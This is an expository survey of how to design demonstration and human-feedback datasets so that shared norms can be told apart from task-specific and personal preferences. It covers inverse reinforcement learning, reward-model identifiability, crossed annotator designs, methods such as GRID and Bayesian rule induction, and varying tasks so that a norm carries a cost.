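# Designing demonstration and feedback datasets so that shared human norms can be identified

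## What it means for data to identify a norm

People in a kitchen make toast, wash dishes and clear tables without breaking plates. Any visitor understands that not breaking plates is a standard that applies whatever the job, and that the others in the room would object if someone ignored it. A robot that learns by watching starts without that understanding. It has only a record of toast, clean dishes and empty tables, with the plates whole at the end. The example comes from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), by Kim, Swamy and colleagues, who wanted robots to learn such rules without anyone having to write them down. What would the robot have to observe before it could conclude that not breaking plates is a standard, rather than a part of making toast?

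A norm is a standard of conduct that people hold themselves and others to across many tasks. A task-specific preference is something a person wants because of the task at hand and would not carry over to another, such as bread browned on both sides. Behaviour mixes the two, and mixes in personal taste as well. Researchers in machine learning, econometrics and educational testing have all worked on versions of the same problem: when does a dataset allow someone to pull such ingredients apart, and how does one collect a dataset that does? (Whether a norm differs from a preference that everybody happens to share is a further question, and a definition has to settle it before any data can.)

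Suppose the robot only watches people make toast and serve it on a wooden board. No plates break, but that fits "never break a plate", "never touch a plate" and "stay near the counter" equally well. Watching people wash dishes rules out the second rule, since they touch the plates, and watching them clear tables rules out the third. Only "never break a plate" fits all three tasks, which is the basic reason to watch people do more than one thing. Kim and colleagues point out that methods that learn from a single task tend to forbid everything the demonstrator did not happen to do. However, "there is no rule" also fits all three tasks. Perhaps nobody had anything to gain by breaking a plate, in which case the plates would have stayed whole even without the norm.

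### Demonstrations, comparisons and the scores behind them

Learning systems get their evidence about people mainly from demonstrations of behaviour, such as a drive across town or an hour of kitchen work, and from annotators' judgments. An annotator usually reads two responses to the same request and chooses the better one. To infer what people want from either kind of data, researchers usually assume that people make choices in pursuit of a high score under a reward function, which assigns numbers to states, actions or responses.

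For behaviour that unfolds over time, the standard setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and the dynamics: the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. Ordinary planning takes the reward as known and looks for the best way to act. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the other way. It starts from the observed way of acting, the policy $\pi$, and looks for a reward function $r$ under which that policy would have been the best one:

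$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. Real people are less consistent than this, so many versions let choices be noisy: the higher an action's total value, counting what it is likely to lead to, the more often the person takes it. The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field and its twin in econometrics, describe a system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

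For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response $y$ has a score $r(y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers the first of two responses depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

A response with score 3 beats one with score 1 about 88% of the time, and a response with score 103 beats one with score 101 just as often.

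Developers of language models use these scores in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a recipe in which they start from a model that can already follow instructions, collect human comparisons of its responses, and fit a reward model to those comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. Reinforcement learning then shifts the first model towards responses that score well. Developers now combine this stage with others, including training on example answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check. The method matters for norms because the reward model has to score responses that nobody compared. If annotators preferred short answers because all their prompts asked for summaries, a reward model that gives short answers higher scores on every prompt will train the language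 model to write bedtime stories that are too short.

### Identifiability, sample size and fit

A quantity is identifiable when the distribution of the data, given stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. One can put this as a test. Take any two reward functions that the assumptions allow and that would generate exactly the same distribution of data. If every such pair agrees on the quantity, the data identify it; a single pair that disagrees is enough to show that they don't. The quantity can be less than the whole reward function. Someone looking for a norm may need only the shared component, the part of several people's or tasks' reward functions that a model treats as common to all. (The model may be wrong to treat it so, and a shared component may turn out to be no norm.)

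Having too little data is a different problem from having data that cannot identify a norm. A learner's estimate of how people make toast will be shaky after ten recorded mornings and steady after ten thousand. But if the toast is always served on wooden boards, even ten thousand mornings won't help the learner distinguish "never break a plate" from "never touch a plate". More generally, Kang (2026) states in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour and the same sequences of states, no estimator that works from those records alone can distinguish them, however rich the records are.

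Accurate prediction does not show that a learner has found the right reward either. Rawat and Rust demonstrate this by defining the reward for each action in each state as the logarithm of how often people take that action there. If someone carrying plates walks around a slippery patch of floor 90% of the time and straight across it 10% of the time, the two rewards are ln 0.9, about −0.11, and ln 0.1, about −2.30. With these rewards, the noisy-choice model predicts that the person takes the detour exactly 90% of the time. This fit is perfect, and it will carry over to new data from the same kitchen.

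The score for the detour already includes everything the person expected the detour to lead to, such as unbroken plates. If someone puts down a mat so that nobody slips, the person starts walking straight across, but the fitted reward still predicts the detour nine times in ten. This happens because the construction gives every state the same future value, so the dynamics don't affect the prediction. A reward function with a separate term for broken plates would have predicted the change. This matters for norms because the reason to learn one is to apply it where nobody has collected data yet.

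Some ambiguity is harmless, though. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of it. Four states with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a perfectly consistent agent the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1: subtract 1, divide by 3, and its behaviour stays the same in every possible environment. They call this representational unidentifiability, and no experiment removes it, any more than an experiment could reveal whether someone "really" thinks in dollars or cents. Experimental unidentifiability is the kind worth worrying about. Two reward functions agree in the environments observed so far and would come apart in some other one, so a well-chosen further environment can settle the matter. (They have to exempt one awkward case. An agent that cares about nothing may behave in any way at all, so no behaviour can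 rule it out.)

Comparisons can't determine the absolute level of Bradley–Terry scores, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that the constant may even differ from prompt to prompt. The data can therefore identify only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and only if every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing and no hidden factor affects both what people see and how they judge it. These differences are enough to rank responses to one prompt, but not always to identify a norm, because a violation cancels out of the comparison when both responses violate the norm equally.

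### Two tasks, two annotators

The most common way for a dataset to fail the test can be shown with a four-cell table and no dynamics. Suppose that an average rating is the sum of a baseline, a task effect and an annotator effect, and that each average covers enough ratings that random variation is negligible. Annotator 1 rates responses on task 1 and gives them an average of 5, while annotator 2 rates responses on task 2 and gives them an average of 9.

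The gap of 4 could arise because the responses on task 2 are 4 points better and the annotators are equally generous, or because the tasks do not differ and annotator 2 is 4 points more generous. A task effect of 10 with an annotator effect of −6 also fits. The data determine only that the two effects add up to 4, and even a million more ratings in the same two cells would not separate them. The kitchen example has the same problem if one household is only ever seen making toast and another only ever washing up. If the second household handles plates more gently, the cause could be the household or the activity.

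Suppose annotator 2 also rates task 1, and the average is 8. On task 1 the two annotators give 5 and 8, so the annotator effect is 3. Annotator 2 gives the two tasks 8 and 9, so the task effect is 1. Adding this one cell separates the two effects, which the million extra ratings could not do.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Task 2 | 6, if effects add | 9 |

The answer assumes that annotator and task effects add. Three cells can't test this assumption, because an additive model with three unknowns can fit any three numbers. A fourth cell, with annotator 1's ratings of task 2, makes a test possible. If the average there is 6, it matches what additivity predicts. If it is 9, moving from task 1 to task 2 raises annotator 1's average by 4 points but annotator 2's by only 1, so there is no single task effect to estimate.

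In a crossed design, different annotators or demonstrators work on the same tasks, instead of each group having its own. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, studied a British clinical examination in which two examiners independently mark the same encounter between candidate and patient. If examiners A to D all work at one centre and E to H at another, the marks alone can't show which group is stricter, because the second centre may have had weaker candidates. If E also examines once at the first centre alongside A, all eight can be compared on one scale. Using such links across 142,030 marks by 1,259 examiners, they estimated that examiner strictness accounted for about 12% of the variation they could attribute to candidates, stations or examiners. Correcting for strictness would have changed the result for about 4%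 of candidates. The calculation again assumes additivity, in this case that E is equally strict at both centres.

Additivity, the assumption that raters differ only in how strict they are, can fail badly. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had eight language models summarise 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every output from 1 to 5. The raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The best and worst models differed by only 0.34, so if each rater had seen different models, a model's score would have depended more on who rated it than on how good it was. Because the design was fully crossed, they could also see that the raters disagreed about which models were better, as well as differing in strictness. One model ranked first or last depending on which rater was left out.

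By the study's estimates, no number of sentences would make the ranking reliable by the usual standard with three raters, whereas 27 raters would make it reliable with the existing 290 sentences. Taste in emoji is very different from a norm, and three people provide little evidence of how much people vary. But the same arithmetic applies to any dataset that collects many items from a small panel of raters.

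Raters can also seem to disagree about quality when they differ mainly in how strictly they score. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found almost no agreement about most qualities of a dialogue when it treated differences between raters as noise. A crossed model with an offset for each rater showed considerable agreement about which dialogues were better, so most of the apparent conflict came from differences in strictness. Assigning separate groups of raters to separate batches is convenient in a large project, but it makes this correction harder. It also adds behaviour peculiar to each batch. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters for a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis modelled such batches.

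### What a designer can vary

Someone planning a dataset can vary the task, the dynamics and the people, as well as who rates what. The task is the obvious one to vary, and useful tasks are those where, as in the kitchen example, breaking a plate or risking one would save the person some trouble. Changing the dynamics but not the task, as with the mat on the slippery floor, separates what people do for its own sake from what they do for its results. Varying the people matters most when they are given the same tasks, for the reason shown in the four cells.

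With written responses, the designer also controls the content of the items. If the polite answers in a collection are also the correct ones, no analysis of that collection can determine whether annotators were rewarding politeness or correctness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make this point generally about perfectly correlated features. To separate the two, someone has to write answers that are correct but rude and answers that are polite but wrong.

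Finally, the form of the question affects what the data can identify. Asking "Which is better?" leaves different things undetermined than asking "Is this one acceptable?", even though both answers depend on the same opinions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves this for a model in which each response's reward follows a bell curve. Pairwise choices alone cannot determine both the centre and the width of the curve. Adding the probability that each response's reward exceeds each of two different thresholds makes both identifiable.

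## What separates a norm from a preference everyone shares

Everyone who uses a certain kitchen walks around the wet patch by the sink, and everyone puts the plates down gently. Both habits hold across people and across tasks, and a record of behaviour shows no difference between them. Yet most people would call only the second one a norm. Someone who walks through the wet patch risks a fall, while someone who bangs the plates about will hear about it from the others. Whether a learner can tell the two habits apart depends on what its designers take a norm to be, and researchers have worked with at least four definitions:

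- the part of the reward function that all people or all tasks have in common;
- a constraint, meaning a limit on conduct that holds in every task, however much someone could gain by crossing it;
- a relation between conduct and approval that stays the same across the conditions in which researchers collect data;
- a social standard, which people keep up because they expect it of one another and may punish anyone who breaks it.

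### Why the shared part of a reward is not unique

The common-reward definition is the easiest to write as an equation. Let $R_k$ be the reward function of person $k$ (or of task $k$), and split it into a shared component $N$ and a specific component $T_k$:

$$R_k(s,a) = N(s,a) + T_k(s,a), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

Suppose the learner even knows every $R_k$ exactly. Take any function $f$ of the state and action, add it to the shared component and subtract it from each specific one:

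$$(N + f) + (T_k - f) = N + T_k = R_k$$

All the rewards stay the same, and so does any behaviour or judgment that depends on them. The shared component differs between the two versions wherever $f$ is not zero, so no amount of such data can identify it. With $f = -N$, nothing is shared. With $f = T_1$, the first person's entire reward becomes the "norm", and everyone else's specific component measures how far they depart from that person. The data do identify the differences between people, because $f$ cancels out of $T_j - T_k$.

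To get a single answer, a modeller has to restrict the specific components, and every restriction is an assumption about people. *Do as the Romans Do* (Chang, Kyi and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example that is useful for comparing these restrictions, in which three agents have rewards $\cos x + x$, $\cos x$ and $\cos x - x$, where $x$ is a single number.

One option is to require that the specific components average to zero. Adding up the equations then gives $\sum_k R_k = K N$, so the shared component is the average reward. For the three agents this is $\cos x$, with specific components of $x$, 0 and $-x$. If the sample leaves out the third agent, the average becomes $\cos x + x/2$. At $x = 2$ the shared component is −0.42 with all three agents and 0.58 with two, so the inferred norm switches from discouraging this position to encouraging it because of who took part. The zero-average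 rule assumes that personal tastes cancel out within the sample, which they won't if the participants share a taste, as members of the same chess club do.

Penalising large specific components has much the same effect, and with a squared penalty the best shared component is again the average. In *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) taught a robot table tennis from demonstrations in several styles, penalising the distance between each strategy's reward and the shared one. They assumed that demonstrators put completing the task ahead of playing in a favourite style. But everyone in their study had the same task, so the shared component was the aim of that task, which someone looking for norms wants to remove.

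Another option is to assume sparsity, meaning that in any given situation most people have no special preference. If more than half of the specific components are zero in a situation, the shared component is the value on which more than half of the rewards agree. The toy agents don't meet this condition, since only the second has a specific component of zero. A workaround is to minimize the sum of the specific components' absolute values, which makes the shared component the median reward. With all three agents the median is $\cos x$, but without the third, any value between $\cos x$ and $\cos x + x$ gives the same minimum. Sparsity suits norms that most people follow, but it fails for norms that most people break and wrongly counts a hobby as a norm if most people share it.

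Finally, a modeller can give the specific components low capacity, so that they can only represent simple functions. If they have to be straight lines through zero, the cosine must be in the shared component. But $f$ can still be any straight line through zero, so the shared component isn't fully determined. For example, a shared component of $\cos x + 5x$ with specific components of $-4x$, $-5x$ and $-6x$ reproduces all three rewards. Low capacity also assumes that tastes are simpler than norms. The opposite often seems more likely, since a norm like "never break a plate" is much simpler than most people's preferences about breakfast.

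### GRID: learning the split with neural networks

Chang and colleagues built a method called GRID (General Reward Inference and Disentanglement), which relies heavily on low capacity. Each record in its data contains the agent, the state, the action and the agent's reward. The reward comes from the simulator or from earlier inverse reinforcement learning. GRID therefore starts after the difficult step of inferring rewards from behaviour, and any mistake in that step carries over.

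A large neural network computes the general reward $R_g$ from the state and action. A smaller one computes the specific reward $R_s$ from the same inputs plus $\omega_p$, a short list of numbers that stands for agent $p$. Training keeps three losses small:

- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between $R_g + R_s$ and the reward in the data.
- The embedding loss measures how badly a further network does at recovering $\omega_p$ from the state, the action and the predicted reward. Its purpose is to make the specific reward reflect who is acting.
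- The emphasis loss is $-e^{R_g}/(e^{R_g}+e^{R_s})$, which falls as the general reward rises above the specific one. Its purpose is to stop the specific reward from explaining everything.

Minimising the emphasis loss oddly favours putting rewards in the general part, which everyone shares, and penalties in the specific part, which belongs to individuals. A reward of +1 gives a loss of −0.73 if it sits entirely in the general part and −0.27 if it sits entirely in the specific part. For a penalty of −1, the two values are swapped.

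In practice the other pressures seem to outweigh this. Chang and colleagues tested GRID on an 8-by-8 grid in Craftax, a simplified Minecraft-like world. One agent collected wood, another stone and a third diamonds, and all three lost points for stepping on lava. The learned general reward was negative at the lava, while the reward for each material appeared only in the specific map of the agent that collected it. The researchers checked this by looking at the maps, which is reasonable for a world this small.

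GRID needs data from situations where agents behave alike and from situations where they differ. For Craftax, the researchers recorded 500 runs from agents after each of 1, 10, 100 and 200 rounds of training, so the data included agents that had learned almost nothing. Human demonstrators who already know about lava would provide few examples of stepping in it.

The harder test used a driving simulator, Highway-Env. Three demonstrators shared a reward for speed and a penalty for crashing, but each preferred a different one of the first three lanes. The researchers trained a new driver on GRID's general reward alone. They compared it with drivers trained by behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrators' actions, and by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers one reward for all the demonstrators. Then they trained each driver further to prefer the fourth lane,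 which none of the demonstrators had favoured.

| Starting point | Shared reward earned | Steps survived | Shared reward after retraining | Share of possible steps in fourth lane after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 34.7 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 35% |
| Behavioural cloning | 29.8 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27% |
| AIRL | 28.8 | 30.4 | 24.3 | 19% |
| Driver trained for the first lane | – | – | 34.0 | 30% |

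The GRID driver survived longer than the original demonstrators, who averaged 33.0 steps, and divided its time more evenly across the lanes. The drivers trained with behavioural cloning and AIRL spent 36% and 37.5% of their time in the second lane, the middle of the three preferred lanes, as expected from methods that average conflicting preferences.

The comparison favours GRID, though, because it had the rewards and the other two methods had only behaviour. The driver in the last row had learned from the true rewards with a preference for the wrong lane, without any separation of its shared reward from its specific one. After retraining, it did nearly as well as GRID, and the gaps in reward and lane use are small enough to be noise.

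The results with looser restrictions are more relevant to identifiability. In the toy example, the specific network's layers were normally 4 units wide and the general network's were 1,024. When the researchers made the specific network as wide as the general one and removed the emphasis loss, the general reward was zero for every $x$ and the specific rewards reproduced everything. This is the case $f = -N$ from the proof. When they restored the emphasis loss but kept the specific network wide, each part contained some of the cosine. The rewards were the same throughout, so the successful split came from the restrictions.

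Even the successful version learned the cosine with a constant added. Such a constant is harmless if an agent can't affect how long a run lasts, but a driver can end a run by crashing. If the general reward is 0.1 too low at every step, then, other rewards aside, a driver gets a higher total by crashing, with a penalty of 0.5, than by driving for more than five further steps. Chang and colleagues rescale the general reward to lie between −1 and 1 before training a driver on it, which sets the zero point by convention because the data don't determine it.

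### Four hard cases

Chang and colleagues use "norms" for both pedestrians obeying a crossing signal and people avoiding a slippery floor. The table shows whether avoiding a slippery floor and three other awkward cases count as norms under each definition.

| | Common reward | Constraint in every task | Stable link with approval | Social standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone avoids a slippery floor | Yes | Yes | Probably, since people everywhere find it sensible | No, unless others would object |
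| Everyone sampled plays chess | Yes | No, if they skip it when busy | Yes, if only chess players judge | No |
| A minority breaks a norm it accepts | Yes, but a weaker one | No, if a single breach rules it out | Yes | Yes |
| A stove needs more room when hot | Only if the shared part depends on heat | Only if the limit depends on heat | Only if the data record heat | Only if others expect it |

People avoid a slippery floor out of prudence, not because a norm forbids walking on it. A robot that only has to get through the same building with the same people can ignore this distinction, but it matters once circumstances change. People in non-slip boots will walk straight across the floor, and nobody will mind. If there were a norm against walking there, for example because someone had just polished the floor, the boots would make no difference.

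A norm is hard to identify from behaviour when a minority doesn't follow it. Suppose eight of ten cooks act as if breaking a plate loses them 10 points, and two act as if it loses them nothing. The average loss is 8 points, just as it would be if all ten cared slightly less. The two careless cooks may reject the norm, or they may accept it and fail to live up to it. Their handling of plates doesn't show which, though their reaction when someone else breaks one might.

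### When the norm depends on context

Suppose people reach over a cold stove at any height, but stay at least 20 centimetres above a warm one and at least 40 centimetres above a hot one. The only fixed minimum distance that fits all of this is zero. A learner that can't observe the temperature would conclude that there is no rule, or that people disagree about it.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, treat the preference as constant and let the context change how much a feature matters. With a linear reward, their model is

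$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i \, \phi'_i\big(\phi_i(s), s\big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is a plain feature such as distance from the stove, $\phi'_i$ is a "calibrated" version that also depends on the rest of the state, and $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it. When the stove is off, the calibrated distance should be the same everywhere, so that two steps away is no worse than ten. Someone who values speed and someone who values safety can agree on this while having very different weights.

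To learn the calibration separately from the weights, the researchers first show a person two states and ask in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, or whether there is no difference. They then ask which states the person prefers and use those answers to determine the weights. In simulations, after the same number of preparatory questions, this method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach equal accuracy. Separating calibration from weights leaves an ambiguity, because doubling a weight and halving the calibrated feature doesn't change the reward. Scaling every calibrated feature to run from 0 to 1 removes this ambiguity, again by convention.

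The method also failed where the random questions covered too little. For example, it didn't always learn that distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off. When 12 people taught the system their own preferences, seven had broadly the same idea of how heat should affect distance from the stove, while the other five each had their own variant. Six agreed on the distance between a sharp utensil and a person. So even after allowing for context, there may be less of a common rule than the example suggests. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also describe the reason to avoid the hot stove as damage to the robot's arm, so this is another case of prudence unless someone else in the kitchen would object.

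### Norms as expectations

In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri defines a social norm partly by what people expect of one another. On her account, a norm exists when enough people know of a rule and know that it applies to a given kind of situation, expect enough others to follow it, believe that others think people ought to follow it, and prefer to follow it on condition that these expectations hold.

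The last condition is what separates norms from shared habits. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does, so brushing one's teeth isn't a social norm, however common it is. But she would not ask for a salary in line with her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. This suggests a kind of variation that the other definitions don't call for: change what people believe about others, and see whether their own conduct changes. It can be as simple as asking someone who always tells the truth whether they would continue in a world where everybody lies. (Someone who would continue has a moral rule in Bicchieri's terms, and not a social norm. A designer who wants to learn that kind of standard too needs a broader definition.)

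Bicchieri also gives two reasons why behaviour alone can't show whether a norm exists. If a norm forbids something, an observer usually sees nobody doing it, and can't tell a prohibition from a lack of interest without asking people what they believe. People may also avoid the situations in which a norm applies. She cites an anthropologist's account of the Ik, hunter-gatherers close to starvation who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and create a debt. The norm of returning favours explains why they did this, though they hardly ever acted on it.

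Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, show how the first problem affects a learning system. In their model, a rule $\nu$ takes an agent's history $h$ and assigns 0 for compliance and 1 for a violation. Each agent $i$ pursues its own reward minus a cost for every rule it breaks:

$$R'_i = R_i - \sum_{\nu} C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

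The learner assumes that everyone complies with the same rules at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of the time, so an occasional breach doesn't rule out a norm. When agents repeatedly act against their own interests in the same way, the learner becomes more confident that a rule exists. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) rests on the same idea, that evidence about a norm adds up across people, whereas evidence about one person's desires doesn't help the learner infer another's. The split is still additive, but here the restriction is on the shared part, which can contain only yes-or-no rules from a list of 68 candidates.

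The simulated agents gathered apples beside a river that needed regular cleaning. After watching three experienced agents for 300 steps, the learner had found 83% of the five rules they followed, but about two thirds of the rules it inferred were not in force. For example, it inferred that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty, because the others cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". A learner would make the same mistake about a floor that everyone avoids out of prudence. The learner also underestimated a real rule. Farmers had a duty to pay the cleaners but had to chase them around the map to do it, and the learner gave this rule a probability of only about 0.4.

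### Judging what other people do

Sanctions can show that a shared practice is a norm when conduct alone cannot. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) describes the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A system that learned arrow-making from them by inverse reinforcement learning might drop the smoke and the dark feathers, since neither seems to help an arrow fly, and so break the group's rules. The best evidence that these are rules comes from the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he doesn't socialise with the village.

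Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. They think such rules are still useful because they give people frequent, low-stakes chances to see whether others will punish violations. In their simulations, groups with many silly rules recovered better when members began to doubt that others would enforce the important ones, provided that the silly rules imposed little burden. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly found that a taboo on a harmless berry helped simulated agents learn to punish violations and to comply.

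Silly rules also complicate sampling. They can vary arbitrarily from group to group, so a researcher who samples many groups and keeps only what all of them share will discard these rules. Sampling a single group would keep them, but it would also keep preferences that the group's members happen to share, such as hobbies.

Asking people about others' conduct could separate norms from shared preferences. Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they follow a habit and whether they would object if someone else didn't. For handling plates gently, 95 might say they follow it and 90 that they would object. The numbers might be 95 and 10 for avoiding the wet floor, and 95 and 2 for playing chess. Conduct alone would not distinguish these three habits, but the second question would. For a norm that many people accept but break, the numbers might be 60 and 90.

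Some experiments suggest that people distinguish norms from preferences. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. The children gave up their own choice of items more often when someone presented an alternative as the convention than as a personal preference. This held even when the speaker was another child.

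People don't punish behaviour simply because it is unusual. Bone, Silva and Raihani (2014), in *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*, let outsiders punish players in a game about contributing to a common pot, and the outsiders did not punish atypical behaviour more often than typical behaviour. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* likewise found that participants in a two-player game mainly punished partners who had exploited them, though more so when most partners cooperated. Some participants punished defection when they had defected themselves. This hypocrisy helps distinguish norms from preferences, because someone who accepts a norm but breaks it might behave the same way. But both experiments concern cheating, which people may dislike with or without a local norm, so they are weak evidence about conventions such as table manners.

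Less encouragingly, people tend to treat what is common as right. In *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, participants judged a behaviour more acceptable for the inhabitants of an imaginary city when a larger number of them did it.

Asking observers whether a norm exists doesn't reliably separate norms from shared preferences either, because their answers may just reflect how common the behaviour is. Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms*, showed people cartoon characters that either moved in straight lines or did not. Participants thought a norm was likely when three quarters of the characters did the same thing and unlikely when only a quarter did, even though nobody in the cartoon enforced anything.

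A researcher can reduce this problem by varying how common a behaviour is separately from how others react to it, and by varying who is being judged. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* reviews research finding that three-year-olds enforce moral rules on everyone but conventional rules only on members of their own group. A dataset with only judgments of outsiders would therefore miss many conventions. Bicchieri points out that people may not enforce a norm at all, so a lack of sanctions is weak evidence that there is no norm.

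A learner may not make good use of sanctions even when the data contain them. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a language model in a group of other models discussing hard exam questions. The group had an arbitrary rule, such as including a smiley in every message, and answered "No response." to a newcomer that broke it. Individual members also had quirks that the group didn't enforce. The newcomers copied these quirks along with the rule. They copied fewer quirks, but still some, when they could compare messages the group had accepted with messages it had refused.

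Wynn and colleagues then limited answers to 200 words and gave the members quirks that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a drawback for them, but the models kept copying the quirks until they had too few words left to follow the rule or give the answer. Even the best model's accuracy and compliance with the real rule both fell by more than half. Most of the models were small, and stronger ones may do better.

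## Varying the task so that the norm has a cost

Many datasets contain demonstrations but no record of objections. A designer can still learn about a norm from demonstrations by choosing tasks in which following it means giving something up. A norm is binding in a situation if it forbids something the person would otherwise gain by doing. The norm against breaking plates isn't binding when people make toast, so their behavior gives no evidence of it.

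### Bounding a penalty

Suppose a walker on the way to the station can go round a garden or cut across it. Crossing saves some minutes, and the learner knows how many. The walker treats the norm against crossing as a fixed penalty in minutes, but the learner doesn't know its size. The walker crosses if the time saved is larger than the penalty and goes round if it is smaller. The table shows six trips by one walker, in order.

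| Gain from crossing | Walker's choice | What the learner knows about the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes round | At least 0 |
| 2 | Goes round | At least 2 |
| 6 | Goes round | At least 6 |
| 17 | Crosses | Between 6 and 17 |
| 11.5 | Goes round | Between 11.5 and 17 |
| 14.25 | Crosses | Between 11.5 and 14.25 |

The first trip shows only that the walker doesn't enjoy trampling on flowers. The first four trips together place the penalty between 6 and 17 minutes, so another trip with a gain of 3 or 30 minutes would add nothing, because the learner can already predict the choice. A gain of 11.5 minutes, the midpoint, would halve the interval whichever way the walker goes. Five trips chosen this way would shrink it from 11 minutes to about 20 seconds.

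The crossing at 17 matters as much as the refusals because it sets an upper limit on the penalty. Without it, the data would fit "never cross, whatever the gain" just as well as a penalty of 7. A designer who deletes every violation as a mistake therefore loses evidence needed to estimate the norm's weight.

Real walkers are less consistent. If the penalty is 12 and the chance of crossing follows the Bradley–Terry curve, the walker crosses on 12% of trips when the gain is 10, 50% when it is 12 and 88% when it is 14, but only about once in 22,000 trips when it is 2. Repeated trips with gains near 12 therefore give a good estimate of the penalty, while trips with small gains add almost no information about it.

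The penalty might not come from a norm, since a walker with hay fever would behave the same way. To rule that out, the designer also needs demonstrations from other people on the same routes and some evidence of what they expect of one another.

### A fixed reward and many known tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea from one penalty to a whole reward function. In task $t$ the person pursues

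$$\theta_\star + R_t$$

where $R_t$ is the reward for the task, which the learner knows, and $\theta_\star$ is a reward that the person brings to every task and the learner doesn't know. Their examples of what $\theta_\star$ might cover include health, financial well-being, and moral and legal principles. Because $R_t$ is known, the learner can't shift value between the two parts as it could when both were unknown. Only a constant remains open, and they fix it by giving one reference state a value of 0.

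The results depend on who chooses the tasks. If the learner does, it can build a world in which the person, starting from any state, either stays there or moves to the reference state. Staying in state $s$ is worth $\theta_\star(s) + R_t(s)$ and leaving is worth 0, so each choice shows whether $\theta_\star(s)$ is above or below $-R_t(s)$. The learner then adjusts the stakes to halve the interval, as with the garden, but for all states at once. If every value starts between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to estimate each to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. The number of tasks grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error.

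This result is strong, but it requires the designer to be able to offer any reward in any state and see what the person would do from each state. That is easier to imagine in a questionnaire or a computer game than in a kitchen.

The other case is one in which the learner has no say over the tasks, and an adversary may even pick them. Here the learner proposes a way of acting, and the person steps in with a demonstration only if the proposal falls short of the best one by more than $\epsilon$. The learner keeps a region of reward functions that are still possible, in the shape of an ellipsoid, and acts as though the centre were correct. Each correction rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre, which is half the region, and the learner draws a new ellipsoid around the rest. With $d$ unknown values, Amin and colleagues prove that the person will have to correct the learner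 at most

$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

times. For two unknown values and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, that is 48 corrections. They also show that in the worst case no learner can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to $d \log(1/\epsilon)$.

A limit on a learner's mistakes does not guarantee that it will identify the penalty. Suppose the learner has narrowed the garden penalty to between 6 and 17, and from then on the adversary offers only gains of 2 and 30. A learner that guesses 11.5 will predict every choice correctly but never find out whether the penalty is 7 or 16. That may be good enough for a robot that only ever faces those gains, but if it faces a gain of 12, it may choose wrongly.

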